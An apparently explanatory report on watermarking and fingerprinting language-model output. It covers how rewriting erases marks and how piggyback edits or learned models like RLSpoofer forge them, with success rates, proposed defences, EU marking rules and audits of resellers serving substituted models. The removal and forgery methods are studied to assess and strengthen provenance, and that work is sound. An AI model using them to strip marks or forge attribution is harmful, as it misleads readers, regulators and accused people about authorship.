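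(1 − *e*)^(*h* + 1)

When each token's score depends on the four preceding tokens, as in SynthID-Text, replacing 10% of the words leaves 59% of the signal. The detector can't separate the surviving scores from the scrambled ones, so the scrambled ones dilute the rest. Because z grows only with the square root of length, a text would need to be nearly three times as long (1/0.59²) to give the same z as before. A provider that only counted the surviving scores would overestimate how much editing the watermark can withstand by a factor of about two.

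Delbianco and colleagues tested how editing and text length affect detection in a simulation of a one-layer tournament. Their detector classified each text as marked, unmarked or inconclusive, with the false acceptance rate set at 1%. After an editor replaced 10% of the tokens, the detector recognised only 23.9% of marked 200-token texts, and about two-thirds were inconclusive. With the same share of tokens replaced, it recognised 89.9% of marked 3,200-token texts. For 1,600-token texts, recognition fell from 87.7% with no editing to 3.3% with 40% of the tokens replaced.

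SynthID-Text normally has many more layers, so these figures are a better guide to how a signal decays than to how well Google's detector performs. The simulation also replaced words with random ones, whereas a human editor might change one paragraph heavily and leave the rest intact.

A watermark detector calibrated only on unedited text can fail badly on edited text. When Delbianco and colleagues tested such a detector on texts with 15% of the tokens replaced, it wrongly classified 80% to 99.8% of watermarked texts as unmarked. Calibrating on similarly edited text kept that error at about 10%, but produced more inconclusive results.

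Mixing in human writing also weakens the mark, even if nobody changes the marked words. Suppose someone adds 800 tokens of human writing to the 200-token text from the earlier example. The added tokens should include about 200 green ones by chance, bringing the total to 290, and z falls from 6.5 to 2.9, below the threshold of 4. The detector could test each passage separately, but each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. *TextSeal* (2026) proposes a localized watermark, which better suits documents that are only partly machine-written.

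Some text is hard to watermark. Li and colleagues tested SynthID-Text with detectors they had calibrated to a 1% false positive rate. The detectors found the watermark in 192 of 200 unaltered continuations of web pages, but in only 113 of 200 responses to a set of general instructions. Many of those instructions probably call for short or factual answers, which offer fewer choices of wording.

### Erasing a mark by rewriting

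MarkSec compares attacks by what the attacker can access. The simplest attacker has only the watermarked text and another language model to paraphrase it. Li and colleagues tried this on outputs from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows their results for web page continuations, averaged over the three models, with the detectors set to a 1% false positive rate.

| Watermark | Detected before rewriting | Mark erased (share of detected texts) | Erased with acceptable quality (share of all texts) |
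|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| Unigram | 81% | 84% | 63% |
| SIR | 72% | 81% | 55% |
| UW | 87% | 95% | 78% |
| DIP | 79% | 94% | 70% |
| SynthID-Text | 97% | 89% | 82% |

Unigram and SIR are variants of the green list, while UW and DIP use the key to change the model's probabilities in ways that should cancel out on average. SIR's 55% doesn't make it the most secure, because its detector missed the watermark in 28% of the texts before anyone had altered them, and those texts don't count as successful erasures.

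Giving attackers more access helped surprisingly little. One attack used the original prompt and the watermarked model's own token probabilities to replace the words that most revealed the watermark. Against SynthID-Text on two of the models, it erased 186 of 191 watermarks, but only 49 of the resulting texts passed an automatic quality check. Plain rewriting erased 178 of 192, and 170 passed.

Li and colleagues also tested five attacks that first infer the watermark's rule and then edit against it, using the green list under four settings. The best of the five succeeded with acceptable quality 60% to 83% of the time, compared with 59% to 80% for the best ordinary rewriting method, so inferring the rule first gave attackers little advantage in removing the watermark.

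A language model, not human readers, scored the quality, and all the marked models were small. The tests also didn't include translation, which replaces nearly every token and so should destroy any mark that depends on exact wording, though a mark tied to meaning might survive. Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a rewriter weaker than the original model makes the text worse, and that someone with an equally good model doesn't need the watermarked one. That argument still holds for the most demanding writing. But a free model may be good enough to rewrite an everyday email or school essay, and a person who only wants to hide the source loses little by using it.

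When a text may have been rewritten, a missing watermark is almost no evidence that a human wrote it. If rewriting erases 89% of SynthID-Text's marks, about 11% of rewritten Gemini texts will still test positive, compared with 1% of unmarked texts. A positive result would then be about 11 times as likely for a rewritten Gemini text as for a human one, and a negative result about 0.9 times as likely, so a negative result hardly changes the odds. Mathematical results also show that, under broad assumptions about what an attacker can do, no watermark can resist every attempt at removal.

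### Forgery by altering marked text

A forged mark could make a threat or a libel appear to come from a company's chatbot. Huang and colleagues distinguish three ways to forge one: editing text that already carries the mark, testing drafts on the detector until one passes, and learning the pattern from samples.

The first approach, piggyback forgery, needs no knowledge of the watermark. The forger asks the service for an ordinary text and changes a few words to reverse its meaning, such as "safe" to "unsafe". Suppose the forger replaces three tokens in the earlier example, which had 90 green tokens out of 200. If each colour depends on one preceding token, this affects at most six colours, so at least 84 green tokens remain and z is still at least 5.6. Even if each colour depends on four preceding tokens, at least 75 remain, for a z of at least 4.1. The detector would correctly report the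 provider's watermark, even though the provider's model never made the altered statement.

This attack exploits the robustness that providers want. A watermark must survive a few edits to be useful for detecting lightly edited AI text, so it will also survive a change from "do" to "do not". Counting green tokens can't distinguish a harmless edit from a malicious one.

The second approach requires access to the detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend monitoring a public detector for users who submit many small variations of the same text, because the detector's results could help an attacker remove the mark. This monitoring would also make it harder for an attacker to search for a forgery.

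### Forgery by learning the pattern

Learned forgery lets the forger control the whole text. Huang and colleagues assumed that the forger can ask the watermarked service to paraphrase texts but has no access to the key, the detector or the details of the scheme. Their program, RLSpoofer, learns from unmarked texts paired with the service's marked paraphrases.

RLSpoofer trains a small model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different outputs and is rewarded for the better ones. It earns more for preserving the meaning and for choosing words that fit the watermarked paraphrase better than the original, especially where several words would work. Training also keeps the model close to the example paraphrases, and success fell by 19 to 37 percentage points without this constraint.

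The researchers tested it on 400 new texts of 500 tokens each. A forgery counted as successful only if the detector accepted it and its meaning stayed close to the original. The table compares the results for a forging model with 4 billion parameters with those of an older method that trained the same model to imitate 10,000 paraphrases.

| Watermark | Older method, 10,000 pairs | RLSpoofer, 100 pairs |
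|---|---|---|
| Green list (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| EWD | 51.3% | 56.5% |
| SWEET | 37.3% | 52.3% |
| Unigram | 28.0% | 54.8% |
| PF | 6.0% | 62.0% |
| PMark | 21.5% | 36.3% |

On the original green list, RLSpoofer's success rate was almost the same, but it needed only a hundredth of the data. It improved far more on PF, a sampling-based watermark that, like SynthID-Text, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over all keys. A provider that keeps using the same key still produces a pattern, and Huang and colleagues argue that RLSpoofer learns this pattern.

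The comparison of 62.0% with 6.0% needs some caution. The older method barely changed the texts for PF, with a similarity in meaning of 0.96 out of 1, so its 6.0% may be little more than the rate at which the PF detector accepts unmarked text. The 62.0% is also the best result from five forging models, the worst of which succeeded 29.0% of the time on PF. The best model's result was also unstable, at about 21% with 50 training pairs and only 25% with 200, but on EWD and SWEET more pairs brought small, steady gains.

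The PF detector may be responding partly to some general change in wording, as well as to its secret pattern. A model trained to forge SWEET passed as PF 47% of the time, although it had never seen PF text. A model trained on PF passed as SWEET only 0.25% of the time.

More access makes forgery easier. In a small test by Li and colleagues, an attacker who could query the service and see its token probabilities produced green-list forgeries that the detector accepted 98% to 100% of the time. Between 47% and 64% of the forgeries were also of acceptable quality. Another method, using only collected samples, passed at most 1% of the time. The detector accepted none of the unmarked texts in any run of 100. RLSpoofer reached 58.0% on the same kind of watermark without the probabilities, so hiding them is not a sufficient defence.

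Neither set of forgery experiments included SynthID-Text. Its resemblance to PF is a reason for concern, but isn't enough to estimate how often attempts to forge it would succeed.

### Defences against forgery

Most defences against piggyback forgery tie the watermark to the meaning of the text. In *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, An, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a program to choose the green list based on the meaning of the whole text. It learns to produce nearly the same list for a faithful paraphrase and a different list when the meaning changes. They tested it against edits that reversed a text's sentiment or inserted toxic content. Such edits leave an ordinary green list mostly intact.

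Two signals can also reveal tampering that one would miss. *DualGuard* (2025) plants two complementary signals, chosen according to the content, and tests them against paraphrasing and piggyback forgery. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) builds on SynthID's tournament, using separate keys for different rounds. It also proves that the combined marks leave the model's average probabilities unchanged.

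*StealthInk* (2025) hides extra information in the text, such as a user number and the time. A provider could compare these with its own records to help expose an invented message. This would help less against piggyback forgery, because the original text came from the recorded user at the recorded time.

The contrastive method, *DualGuard* and *StealthInk* all appeared before RLSpoofer, so their original tests couldn't include it. The nearest evidence comes from PMark, which also ties its mark to meaning. PMark was the hardest of the six watermarks for RLSpoofer to forge, but the attack still succeeded against it more than a third of the time.

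Providers can also make the pattern harder to learn. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest choosing at random among several secret keys for each response, so that the preferences in a large sample cancel out. The detector then has to test every key and apply a stricter threshold to each, which makes it somewhat less sensitive. Cryptographic designs can make forgery provably hard under stated assumptions.

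### What a high z-score establishes

The z-score compares a text with what a writer who knew nothing about the key would produce. With the green list at a threshold of 4, a positive result is about 30,000 times as likely for a marked text as for an unmarked one (0.984/0.00003). It is at most 1.7 times as likely for a marked text as for a forgery by someone who succeeds 58% of the time, and about equally likely for both if the forger is the attacker whose forgeries passed 98% to 100% of the time. A higher z-score doesn't necessarily help, because a good forgery, or a long marked text with three altered words, can also score high.

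A detector may also run many tests. Even at a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 per test, a university that checks 100,000 human-written essays against ten providers' keys should expect about thirty false alarms. Someone who reports only the highest score without saying how many texts and keys they tried makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Some detectors don't produce a z-score. For SynthID-Text, Dathathri and colleagues also developed a scoring function that learns from examples how marked and unmarked texts score. *TextSeal* avoids trained scoring and calculates a z-score from the raw scores instead. Its reasons are that a trained detector depends on its training texts, and that a false positive in a legal setting can be a wrongful accusation.

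Even a genuine watermark doesn't prove that the system wrote the document. Delbianco and colleagues list quotation and mixed authorship among the complications. An essay could test positive because a student asked a chatbot to polish it, and an article could test positive because a journalist quoted a long chatbot answer to criticise it. An ordinary watermark also doesn't identify the user, so it can't show who requested or sent the text.

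The mark might not come from the provider's own model. The older method in Huang and colleagues' comparison trained a model on watermarked paraphrases, and the detector then accepted much of that model's output. The method was meant for forgery, but a developer who trained a model on a competitor's answers for commercial reasons might reproduce the competitor's mark by accident. The watermark would then be evidence about the model's training, not about which company served the text.

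### Who marks text, and what the law requires

Google has given the clearest public account of watermarking text in a major product. Dathathri and colleagues reported in October 2024 that SynthID-Text was marking responses in Gemini. In July 2026, Massin named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in Google's provenance work (*Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). SynthID also covers images and other media, so these partnerships don't establish that the companies watermark their text.

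Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way and to make them detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". According to Delbianco and colleagues, the duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. It doesn't apply to tools that assist with standard editing without substantially changing the user's text, so an email that AI has only polished may legally carry no mark.

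On 10 June, the European Commission announced the final version of a voluntary code that sets out how companies can comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) normally asks for two kinds of marking, a watermark and digitally signed metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which signatories must apply to any text longer than 200 tokens.

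According to the code, text watermarks may be less reliable than other marks. Signatories must normally offer free detection, but until better methods exist, they may limit text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers. This restriction also keeps casual forgers from using the detectors to test their drafts. Users with access can download a digitally signed result that includes a digest of the tested text, which makes it harder to pass the result off as one for a different text.

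Companies may also log their output or use detectors that look for signatures nobody planted, but only as a supplement. Bontcheva and colleagues state that these detectors were not mature enough to meet the law's requirements when the code came out.

Requiring a text to be marked doesn't guarantee that anyone can detect the mark. In the simulation where two-thirds of lightly edited texts gave inconclusive results, the texts were exactly 200 tokens long, the code's minimum. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code has no specific numerical measure of effectiveness, which depends instead on whether people can access and understand the results.

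By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for providers, according to the European Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the law and show by other means that their marking is adequate. Signing commits a company to marking text but doesn't prove that all its products already do so. Meta's announcement, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), mentions a trial tool for recognising images made with Meta AI.

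Other rules are less strict about text. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require a hidden label in a file's metadata but only encourage watermarks. The required label can disappear when someone copies the text into a message. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text.

These rules are hardest to apply to open-weight models. The green list and SynthID-Text both work in the software that samples the tokens, not in the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model with different software and produce unmarked text.

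## What can be proved about signatures and forgery

An imitator who reproduced a model's answer probabilities exactly would pass every test of those answers, however many the tester collected. A tester who collects enough answers will expose a less exact imitation, but this can take tens of thousands. Under one theorem, an attacker who can judge output quality can remove any watermark. Some newer watermark designs make certain forgeries about as hard as forging a digital signature. All of these results depend on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

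### How fast evidence accumulates

Suppose a tester keeps asking a service to call heads or tails. The claimed model answers "heads" 70% of the time, and a suspected substitute does so 30% of the time. Each "heads" multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the claimed model by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each "tails" divides it by the same amount. If the answers are independent, the logarithms of these ratios add up. When the claimed model is the one answering, the average gain per answer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

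D(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities of each possible answer under the claimed model *P* and the substitute *Q*. With natural logarithms, the divergence in the example is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.3) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.7), or about 0.34 nats. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 corresponds to 6.9 nats, which takes about 21 answers on average. Because answers vary by chance, the ratio will have reached 1,000 after exactly 21 answers only about 55% of the time. A tester who wants a 95% chance needs about 45.

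The cost rises steeply as the substitute gets closer to the target's 70%.

| Substitute answers "heads" | Nats per answer | Answers for a ratio of 1,000, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.34 | 21 |
| 50% | 0.082 | 84 |
| 60% | 0.022 | 320 |
| 69% | 0.00024 | about 29,000 |
| 70% | 0 | no number is enough |

Once the gap is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. No test avoids this, because a likelihood-ratio test already has the lowest possible false rejection rate for any given false acceptance rate. Real testers do worse than the table, since they have to estimate the claimed model's probabilities and usually don't know the substitute's.

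The tester's one advantage is that evidence from different questions adds up. If an imitator matches the target on 39 questions, the tester can still detect it from its answer to the fortieth.

The GhostPrint experiments in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* show that asking more questions makes forgery easier to detect. A small Phi-3 model tuned to pass three tests at once passed Model Equality Testing more than half the time until the auditor used over 30 questions, with ten answers to each. The best version tuned for a single test passed less than half the time at 20 questions.

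### What a small update can imitate

The same paper proves three results about how closely a cheap model can match an expensive one. They concern a single step in which a network multiplies a vector *x* representing the text by a matrix of weights. Call the expensive model's matrix *W* and the cheap model's matrix *W*′. The fine-tuning used in GhostPrint adds a correction *AB*, the product of two narrow matrices. The correction's rank, the number of independent directions in its output, is at most a small number *r*, which was 16 in the experiments. The correction has to cancel the difference *R* = *W* − *W*′.

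The first result says that it can't cancel everything. If *W* has rank *k*₁, *W*′ has rank *k*₂, and *r* is less than *k*₁ − *k*₂, then

min over *A*, *B* of max over ‖*x*‖ = 1 of ‖*Wx* − (*W*′ + *AB*)*x*‖ ≥ σ⁺(*R*)

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and σ⁺(*R*) is the smallest one above zero. If *W* has rank 100 and *W*′ has rank 60, *R* has a rank of at least 40. After a correction of rank 16, what remains has a rank of at least 24, so some input will always give a different output. But σ⁺(*R*) could be tiny, and an auditor might then need an enormous number of answers to notice the difference.

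The second result is better news for the imitator. If the auditor's questions resemble one another, their vectors vary mainly along a few directions, and the correction can concentrate on those. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variance along each direction, from largest to smallest. Then

min over *A*, *B* of the average of ‖*Wx* − (*W*′ + *AB*)*x*‖² ≤ ‖*R*‖² × (λ₍ᵣ₊₁₎ + λ₍ᵣ₊₂₎ + …)

where ‖*R*‖ is the largest singular value of *R*. Suppose that ‖*R*‖ and the total variance are both 1. If 16 directions account for 96% of the variance, a correction of rank 16 can bring the average squared error down to 0.04 or less. If the variance is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the bound is 0.984, which promises the imitator almost nothing. LLMmap's crafted questions are narrow in this sense, which may be why GhostPrint did so well against them.

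The third result is about auditors whose software looks at only a few features of an answer. Let *C* be a weight matrix in that software. The largest error visible through *C*, after the best possible correction, is exactly

σ₍ᵣ₊₁₎(*C*ᵀ*R*)

the (*r* + 1)-th largest singular value of *C*ᵀ*R*. This is zero whenever the rank of *C* is at most *r*. If the software measures ten features, a correction of rank 16 can match all ten on every input, even if the two outputs differ in hundreds of other ways.

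All three proofs apply to a single linear map. A real model chains many of them with nonlinear steps in between, where errors can grow, shrink or cancel. Networks with different weights can also give the same answers, so the first result doesn't prove that a small model can never imitate a large one. The other two results don't guarantee that an attack on a whole model will work.

### A random walk away from the watermark

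Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove an impossibility result for what they call strong watermarks, meaning marks that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without making the text noticeably worse. Their attacker starts with a marked response and repeats three steps:

1. Change a short stretch of the text at random.
2. Check whether the new text answers the prompt at least as well as the original did.
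3. Keep the change if it does, and undo it otherwise.

The attack is a random walk through the set of good responses. After enough steps, its position barely depends on where it began. The attacker never used the secret key, so the final text is practically independent of it, and the detector will flag it only as often as it flags unmarked writing. The attacker doesn't need to know which watermark the provider uses. The text's meaning may also change along the way, since a student hiding their use of a chatbot only needs an essay that would get the same grade.

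In the theorem, ε is the detector's false positive rate, *s* is the chance that a random change preserves quality, and *t* is the number of steps after which the walk's position barely depends on where it started. The attacker succeeds with a probability of about (1 − ε)/2 after a number of attempted changes proportional to *t*/*s*. If the false positive rate is 10%, this probability is about 45%. The probability is halved because the theorem assumes the walk is well-behaved only when it starts from a response of at least median quality. If the walk is well-behaved from nearly every starting point, the probability approaches 1 − ε, or 90%.

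The theorem assumes that the attacker can judge quality and can make random changes that often preserve it. It also assumes that these changes can lead from any good response to any other through good responses alone, and that after a reasonable time the result hardly depends on the starting response. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker can judge quality by arguing that judging a text is no harder than writing it. If a prompt has only one good answer, the attacker can't change that answer without making it worse, but it can't carry a watermark either.

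They also tried the attack on a small Llama model, using a weaker model to make the changes. The green list's average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the original texts only slightly, with an average score of −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Do the assumptions hold?

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the walk erases all trace of its starting text. They took two responses to the same prompt, altered one up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which of the two the result came from. The models answered correctly in all 4,555 tests, though a few cases needed a stronger model. The walks had therefore not run long enough for the theorem to apply.

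This is weaker evidence for watermarks than it sounds, because a text can lose the word choices that carried the mark and still keep a plot or argument that reveals its origin. The theorem guarantees removal once no trace of the original text remains, but an attacker can remove the mark well before that point.

The second test examined automatic quality judges. The best one had an F1 of 77% against human judgments, and mistakes accumulate over hundreds of steps. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the whole attack on three watermarks with seven ways of editing, and it removed the watermark 26% of the time on average. That estimate fell to 10% after volunteers checked whether the edits had preserved quality.

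That average includes methods an attacker would soon abandon, such as swapping single words. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the watermarks, SIR, while keeping the text's quality acceptable in an estimated 49% of attempts. The best results against the other two were 23% and 18%. The volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination, so these figures are rough.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether a path connects all good responses. For example, *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both excellent answers to a prompt that asks for a story. Turning one into the other by small edits would probably produce some muddled mixtures along the way, which the quality check would reject. An attacker could get around this by tolerating temporary dips in quality or by making larger changes.

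*Disappearing Ink* (2025) objects that a perfect judge of quality can't exist for computer code, because it would have to decide whether any given program does what the prompt asked. That problem is closely related to the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs. However, an attacker only needs to judge one program at a time, and running some tests may be enough. Code watermarks would be vulnerable even if the objection held, because the paper's main result is a different attack that breaks a common type of them.

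Even if the theorem's assumptions fail, simpler attacks may work. In tests by Li and colleagues, ordinary rewriting erased most of the marks without any random walk. Zhang and colleagues' result does not rule out weak watermarks, which are guaranteed to survive only specified changes, such as a limited number of replaced words.

### Surviving edits without accepting forgeries

Piggyback forgery, such as changing "safe" to "unsafe" in watermarked text, works because watermarks survive small edits. A digital signature would prevent it, but Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, note that earlier watermarks built on digital signatures lost robustness to edits.

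The usual guarantee against false positives covers only people whose writing is independent of the secret key, so it doesn't help against forgery. Strictly, those are people who have never seen marked text or used the detector. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, consider this assumption unrealistic now that language models are so widely used. They propose judging a detector against an imaginary ledger of every prompt and response. A text counts as the provider's if it matches the ledger under a stated rule, such as one that lets at most one word in ten differ from a recorded response. A false positive is then any text that the detector accepts but the rule excludes, even if a forger wrote it after studying thousands of marked responses.

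Song and Shahabi conjectured in December 2025 that cryptography could supply a watermark that was both unforgeable and usefully robust. Two months later, they and Lin published one that tolerates replaced words. The watermark is robust because its detector accepts any text close to something the attacker received from the model, and unforgeable because the detector rejects all other text. Both properties hold against any attacker with realistic computing power, apart from a negligible chance of failure.

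The design relies on a property-preserving hash, which lets a checker work out whether two texts differ in only a few places. An ordinary hash gives a completely different digest when one letter changes. The provider signs the digest and hides the signed result in the generated text, using a method that tolerates edits. Without the keys, no efficient program can tell the output from unmarked text, so an attack such as RLSpoofer would have no pattern to learn. In one version, the provider can publish the key for checking marks without making them easier to forge.

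A text would still pass detection if a forger changed "safe" to "unsafe", because the altered text is close to the original. Lin and colleagues' detector therefore also recovers the original passage, so that a reader can see what the model wrote. Their construction handles substitutions but not insertions or deletions, which shift every word that follows. It is consistent with the impossibility result, since a thorough rewrite would still remove the mark.

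*Let Watermarks Speak* (Bai, 2025) describes a forgery that requires no editing of the model's text, so the watermark is genuine. Someone asks a chatbot how to cook a steak and is told to sear it in a hot pan and finish it in the oven. They then publish this as the chatbot's answer to a question about what to do with a dead pet.

Bai's remedy is to hide a hash of the prompt in the response, one bit at a time, and then hide a hash of each new passage in the next one. The hidden bits survive light editing but don't match a false prompt or an altered passage, so the detector can report that the text came from the model and that somebody has changed it. It can also help locate the change. However, a one-line answer may not have room for all the hidden bits, and the last passage has nothing after it to carry its hash. An innocent correction also causes the same mismatch as a malicious one, so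 a person still has to judge what the change means.

### The ellipse signature

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2026), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found a signature in a model's output probabilities that is hard to forge even though nobody planted it. Just before a model scores the possible next tokens, it rescales its internal vector to a fixed length, so all such vectors lie on a sphere. The final layer stretches, rotates and shifts this sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. Every model has its own ellipse because the stretching and rotation depend on its weights.

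A flat example shows how the check works. Suppose the final layer stretches a circle of radius 1 to three times its width. Every output (*a*, *b*) then satisfies

*a*²/9 + *b*² = 1

The point (1.8, 0.8) passes, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A forger who guessed (1.8, 0.9) would get 1.17 and fail. For a real model, the verifier takes the logarithms of the token probabilities, subtracts their average, reverses the final layer's operations and checks that the resulting vector has length 1.

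This check needs only one generated token, whereas a green list needs dozens. Finlayson and colleagues compared outputs from several open models, and each output was always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. This held even for two consecutive versions of Olmo 2 saved near the end of training.

To forge the signature without the weights, an outsider would have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. An ellipse in *d* dimensions has *d*(*d* + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and determining them takes about as many outputs. For Llama 3 8B, where *d* is 4,096, that is about 8.4 million outputs. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, collecting the outputs would cost up to about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters.

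Fitting the ellipse is harder still. The best known method's running time grows with the sixth power of *d*, so doubling *d* multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed the method on 64 processors for up to 256 dimensions and extrapolated to about 16,000 years for Llama 3 70B. They warn against taking that number literally. The estimate also doesn't prove that the signature is secure, because someone may find a faster method or a way to produce new points without fitting the ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues therefore call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable.

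Forging the signature is easy for anyone who has the final layer's weights, since they can put any vector on the ellipse. A company reselling an open-weight model could therefore run a cheaper model and pass its output through the real model's last layer. Verifiers also need the ellipse, so anyone who can check the signature can forge it. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party to settle disputes over whether the model produced a particular output. The third party wouldn't need the prompt or the rest of the weights.

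The third party would, however, need the model's log-probabilities, because the ellipse leaves no trace in ordinary text. The full check requires them for at least *d* tokens, which means thousands for a large model. If a service reveals only the top few, a verifier can sometimes rule a model out but can't confirm it. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that gave any access to log-probabilities, and customers could get enough of them only through workarounds on a few models. A forger would use the same access to collect outputs, so a provider that withholds it protects the signature but also prevents customers from checking it.

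Even with full access, the check covers each token separately. A forger could save genuine probability vectors from many conversations and string them together into a sentence the model never produced, and each vector would still pass. Finlayson and colleagues suggest catching this with a log of all outputs, or with software that reconstructs the preceding text from each vector and checks that the reconstructed texts are consistent with each other.

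## Audits of commercial AI services

In four audits of commercial AI services, the failure rate ranged from 4% to 46%. Most of that spread comes from differences in who sold the models and what the auditors counted as a failure. The best-supported finding is that one endpoint served Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

### The four audits

| Audit | What the auditors tested | What counted as a failure | Failures |
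|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 endpoints for Llama models, summer 2024 | Answers differ from those of Meta's published weights | 11 (35%) |
| *Real Money, Fake Models* | 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, late 2025 | Another model is the best match | 11 (46%) |
| Bruckner | 34 pairs of hosts serving the same model, July 2026 | The hosts' answers are further apart than those of the most similar different models | 10 (29%) |
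| Parikh | 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, October 2026 | Another model is the best match | 4 (4%) |

Gao and colleagues audited nine companies with Model Equality Testing. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at full precision and at 16-bit precision, and an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four. Microsoft's and Together's all passed. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together, which the paper discloses.)

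Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But the cause may have been a setting rather than a different model. In the sample answers that Gao and colleagues print, Perplexity's service gave the same publisher and year three times when continuing a passage about a book, while the original model varied them. A lower temperature could explain the repetition.

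*Real Money, Fake Models* is about unofficial resellers, which sell access to proprietary models through their own accounts, bypass the developers' regional restrictions and don't document where they send requests. The researchers found 17 of these resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers, whose results may therefore describe the wrong model. They used LLMmap to test eight models at each of three popular resellers.

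In four of the 11 failures, the best match was a model from another developer. For example, two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In the other seven, the best match was a different model from the same developer. Two of these endpoints, sold as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, matched the larger GPT-4o and GPT-5, respectively. A reseller gains little by serving a more expensive model than the customer paid for, so a classifier error or a routing mistake is a more likely explanation for those two than deliberate substitution.

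The GPT-5 cases are also puzzling because both endpoints scored within 8 percentage points of the real GPT-5 on competition maths problems, where a model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. The resellers may have sent different requests to different models, or LLMmap may have returned the nearest candidate because the true model wasn't on its list. In a trial on six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap was wrong only 4% of the time, but six endpoints can't represent everything a reseller might do.

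An endpoint can also match the right model and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical licensing questions averaged 37% there, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. Its accuracy on a legal test was at least 40 percentage points lower. The researchers suspect that the resellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The three resellers' medical scores were within one point of each other, which suggests a common cause, such as a shared supplier.

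Bruckner and Parikh both used OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to one of many hosting companies. Bruckner compared hosts of the same model and flagged a pair if the distance between their answers exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. Because 95% of different-model pairs also exceed this threshold, he overstates the result when he describes the ten flagged pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure was 0.392 from GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service, less than the typical 0.463 between different models. The most extreme pair, Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail, was 0.716 apart.

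Parikh sent 96 one-word questions, four times each, to 96 endpoints serving 13 open-weight models. The audit cost $7.20. For 92 of the endpoints, the advertised model was the best match among 94 candidates.

### Why the failure rates differ

Parikh also ran an equality test on the same answers, comparing each endpoint with other hosts of the same model. The test flagged 22 endpoints, or 23%, including the four mismatches. The other 18 still matched the advertised model better than any other candidate. Settings explain some of the differences. Of 15 DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints, 11 reasoned before almost every answer, three never did, and one did so 38% of the time. An endpoint can also fail because of the hosts in its comparison group. Both endpoints that matched Maverick failed, probably because their group included the endpoint serving Gemma 4.

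Other equality tests are even stricter. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, flagged differences in 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same model, and attributed them to quantization and low-level software. Of the nine commercial endpoints that Wang and colleagues checked, Model Equality Testing rejected eight, the rank-based test seven and AgentProv two.

Audit results also depend on the threshold for failing an endpoint. Wang and colleagues used a 5% significance level for Model Equality Testing, while Gao and colleagues used 1% and failed an endpoint only if the test rejected it in at least five of ten repeats. This difference may partly explain why the method rejected eight of nine endpoints in Wang and colleagues' audit and 11 of 31 in Gao and colleagues' audit, although the models and dates also differed.

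*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to reduce false alarms by setting the threshold from a range of legitimate configurations instead of one. On 26 endpoints that the researchers treated as honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. In 13 of 16 test settings, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a service that replaced 10% of its answers.

Identification is more lenient because a heavily compressed copy of the right model passes as long as no other candidate is closer. Parikh's 92 matches therefore don't show that customers received the precision they paid for.

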